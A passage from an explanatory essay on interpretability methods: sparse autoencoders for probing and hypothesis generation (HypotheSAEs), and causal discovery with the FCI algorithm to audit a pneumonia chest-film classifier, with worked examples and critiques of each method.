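Some of the loss happens inside the SAE. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activity lost only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.048 on new ones. A reconstruction can therefore look adequate in an ordinary test and still lack information that matters when the data change. Similarly, in intensive-care records, SAE features predicted death less well than the activity they came from.

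SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar cues before the final comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team made SAE research a lower priority but kept using SAEs to explore data and debug models.

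In a discussion of the post, the researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe, because the probing experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a near-tie would have been acceptable, but that a large gap means the SAE did not find the right concept. This reply is convincing if the aim is to detect harmful requests, but less so as a criticism of SAEs as descriptions of a network, because the network may have no single concept of harmful purpose, and a linear probe can add up hundreds of weak cues.

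Marks also described an intermediate case, in which the user knows the concept but has no labels that isolate it. In one experiment, a classifier was trained to predict people's occupations from biographies in which occupation and gender were correlated. A user who recognised the gender-related features could switch them off without any data that separated gender from occupation. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

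This could matter for chest films. If every film with an effusion in an archive also shows a drain, a probe trained on the archive's effusion labels can't learn to distinguish the two. An SAE trained on a broader collection, where drains and fluid also occur separately, might have a feature for each.

### Generating hypotheses from text

The best evidence for discovered features comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Its method, HypotheSAEs, takes texts paired with outcomes, such as restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and proposes properties of the text that predict the outcome.

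1. A ready-made model turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and an SAE learns features from these vectors without seeing the outcomes.
2. A regression predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that sets most of its coefficients to zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until exactly as many features remain as they want hypotheses.
3. A language model compares texts on which a feature is strongly active with texts on which it is weakly active, and proposes several names. A second model applies each name to 200 other texts, and the name that matches the feature best becomes the hypothesis.

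The last check uses texts held out from the earlier steps. A language model marks which of them fit the name, and the researchers test whether these marks predict the outcome, without using the SAE's own values.

Movva and colleagues applied HypotheSAEs to headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. In two other text collections, they built the outcome from known topics and measured how well each method recovered those topics. HypotheSAEs again did best, by at least 0.06 on a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall.

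They also worked out how much a poor name can cost. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. The value of S for the name and the value for the feature can differ by at most

(1 − m) / q,

where m is the lower of the name's precision and recall, and q is the share of texts that the name doesn't fit or the share on which the feature is inactive, whichever is smaller.

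The invented effusion feature had a precision of 75 per cent and a recall of 60 per cent, which gives 0.4/0.95, or 0.42. If death were 50 percentage points more common among patients whose films activate the feature, the formula would guarantee a difference of only 8 points for effusion itself. With precision and recall both at 95 per cent, it would guarantee about 45 points. A predictive feature with a mediocre name may therefore lead to a hypothesis that predicts very little, so the final check has to use the name.

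The headlines come from experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors one of two headlines for the same article, so any difference in clicks within a pair is an effect of the headlines. Headlines that mention surprise got more clicks, and those with a question for the reader got fewer. But the experiments did not randomise surprise separately from the headlines' other features. Headlines that mention surprise might also be longer or focus on different subjects, and those differences could explain the extra clicks.

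*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses part of this problem by changing the second step so that the regression accounts for other variables, such as length. This works only for variables the researcher has thought of and measured.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) takes its features from an SAE trained on separate text and pairs them with formal statistical tests. Because the features are fixed before anyone looks at the new data, a researcher can test all of them and correct for the number of tests. With 16,384 features, for instance, the simplest correction lowers the usual significance threshold of 0.05 to about 0.000003. Only strong effects would pass, but the researcher would not have to set aside data to choose the features.

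SAEs may not be the best way to generate hypotheses. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) presents ExperiGen, in which language models repeatedly propose and test hypotheses. In its developers' own comparison, ExperiGen found more valid hypotheses than HypotheSAEs at every dataset size, and the two methods' computing costs grew at a similar rate.

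### Discovery in biology

Researchers can easily check a hypothesis about headlines on more headlines, but checking one in biology usually requires an experiment. Peng, Movva and colleagues cite work by Adams and others, who trained SAEs on models of protein sequences and found features that predict properties such as stability at high temperatures. They describe the results as hypotheses about how a protein's structure determines its function, and they report no laboratory confirmation. To test one, a biologist could change the amino acids on which the feature is active, make the altered protein and measure the temperature at which it unfolds. Ideally, another laboratory would repeat this on proteins the SAE had never processed.

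*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Stevens, Beattie and colleagues, 2025) describes similar potential in scientific archives, which hold hundreds of petabytes of data on genomes, ecosystems and the climate. But the gene repression tests on Geneformer showed that a plausible match with existing knowledge isn't enough.

### Expert labels and a search for hidden causes

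Sani and colleagues instead started with features that experts had already defined. A finding can correlate with a network's output without affecting it, so labels alone would not have answered their question. They therefore combined the labels with causal discovery, which uses patterns of statistical dependence to infer which variables could cause others.

Their method first trains the network on images as usual and records its predictions. The researchers then give only the labels and predictions to an existing algorithm, FCI. It starts by linking every pair of variables and removes a link if the two variables become independent when some of the others are held constant. It then uses the pattern of missing links to work out where arrowheads belong. The researchers also tell FCI that a prediction can't cause anything in the image. The possible results for a feature Z and the prediction Ŷ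 are as follows.

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z is not a cause, but something unmeasured affects both |
| Z ○→ Ŷ | Z is a cause, or something unmeasured affects both, or both are true |
| No link | Z and the prediction are independent once certain other features are held constant |

This requires two main assumptions. The first is that a few features, measured or not, account at least approximately for the network's predictions. The second is that any independence in the data reflects a missing causal link rather than two effects that cancel out.

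### The missing circle

To illustrate the method, Sani and colleagues simulated a person who responds to some images but not others. The images combine horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles in different ways. Only vertical bars and circles make a response more likely. Rectangles are more common in images with a circle or a horizontal bar, and horizontal and vertical bars tend not to occur together. A network trained on 5,000 images predicted the responses to new images with 81 per cent accuracy, which is about as good as possible because the responses are partly random. The researchers then gave FCI the predictions and the labels for every shape except the circle.

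The simulation's equations show how an algorithm can detect that something is missing. The person responds to about 58 per cent of images without a vertical bar, whether or not they have a horizontal bar. But among images with neither kind of bar, the person responds to 60 per cent of those with a rectangle and 55 per cent of those without, so rectangles are still associated with responses.

Horizontal bars make rectangles more common, but they don't make responses more common when the vertical bar is held constant, so rectangles don't cause responses. A response can't put a rectangle in the image either. Something unmeasured must therefore affect both rectangles and responses, and here it is the circle.

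(Sani and colleagues write that horizontal bars are independent of the response even without holding anything constant. By their own equations this is wrong: the person responds to 69 per cent of images with a horizontal bar and 81 per cent of those without, because horizontal bars seldom occur with vertical ones.)

FCI correctly marked the vertical bar as a possible cause of the network's predictions and put a double-headed arrow between the rectangle and the predictions. A ranking of features by correlation with the output could have listed the rectangle as important. The arrow also shows that the list of features is incomplete, but not which feature is missing.

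### Seven findings and 239 chest films

For their medical test, Sani and colleagues took 120 films that a radiologist had marked as pneumonia and 120 whose reports listed no findings, then dropped one film with missing information. A program had extracted labels for seven findings from the radiologists' reports: an enlarged heart, atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung), effusion, infiltration (a hazy area in the lung), mass, nodule and pneumothorax (air around the lung). A network trained on the films classified about 75 per cent of the test films correctly. The researchers then ran FCI on 100 random resamples of the data and counted how often it identified each finding as a cause or possible cause of the network's output.

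Atelectasis, infiltration and effusion did so consistently, while the other four mostly did not. Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia, but they say medical experts should check the results.

They also applied LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter most for a prediction. These highlighted large areas of the lung, which doesn't help distinguish an effusion from a pneumothorax in the same place. In a similar experiment with 3,538 photographs of birds, FCI identified wing shape and wing pattern, while the highlighting methods could only highlight the bird's body.

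The way the researchers chose the films weakens the X-ray result. The comparison films had no findings in their reports, so presumably all seven of their labels were zero. If so, every film with an effusion label was a pneumonia film. Any network that could tell the two groups apart would then give higher scores to films with effusions, even if it ignored the fluid and responded to something else that pneumonia patients share. FCI allows for hidden common causes, and the links from the three findings sometimes left this possibility open. Resampling can't solve the problem, because every resample has the same gap between the groups. Comparison films with effusions but no pneumonia would have made a better test.

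The method also has more general costs.

- **Missing labels.** The researchers had no labels for exposure or scanner settings, which they acknowledge could have been informative. FCI may show that something is missing, but a person still has to think of what it is.
- **Small data.** Seven yes-or-no findings have 128 possible combinations, or fewer than two films for each on average. With so few films, a real dependence can easily go undetected, and FCI will then remove a link that should stay.
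- **Overlapping labels.** FCI can fail if one label follows from another, as "large effusion" implies "effusion".
- **No known answer.** Nobody knows the true causes of the network's output, so there is nothing against which to score the graph. Editing the films and running the network again would provide a check.

One advantage is that FCI needs only the network's predictions. A hospital could therefore audit a commercial product without access to its internal activity.

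### Combining discovery with expert definitions

Sani and colleagues think that features generally become harder to interpret the more they come from the data instead of from people. They tried several automatic methods and rejected them all. One relied on a detector trained with labelled objects, so it wasn't really driven by the data. Others, such as autoencoders, produced compact codes that might not mean anything to a user.

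Newer designs weaken this trade-off by finding concepts in the data and then putting them in a readable form. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains an SAE on the activity of CLIP, a model that represents images and words in the same space. It names the SAE's directions using the representations of words from a large vocabulary, then trains a classifier on the named features. Earlier classifiers of this kind usually used a list of concepts that someone had written in advance. Some of the trade-off remains, because the vocabulary may have no suitable word for a direction, and even the best available word may be wrong.

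HypotheSAEs goes further by using new annotations instead of the feature in its final test. The same approach could supply the labels that Sani and colleagues lacked. For the pneumonia classifier, it might work like this.

1. Train an SAE on a large archive of unlabelled films. On half of the hospital's own patients, find the features that best predict the classifier's output after accounting for the seven known findings.
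2. Show radiologists and technicians the films that activate each feature. They either write a definition, such as "lower half of the film underexposed", or reject the feature.
3. Have them label the other half of the patients by these definitions, without seeing the features' values.
4. Run FCI on the old and new labels together. If exposure was the hidden common cause behind a double-headed arrow, the arrow should disappear, just as the one between the rectangle and the prediction would if the circle had a label.
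5. Change the exposure of some films, run the classifier on them again and see whether its output changes.

The third step takes the most expert time. Labelling 239 films for ten new concepts would take about ten hours at 15 seconds per judgement.
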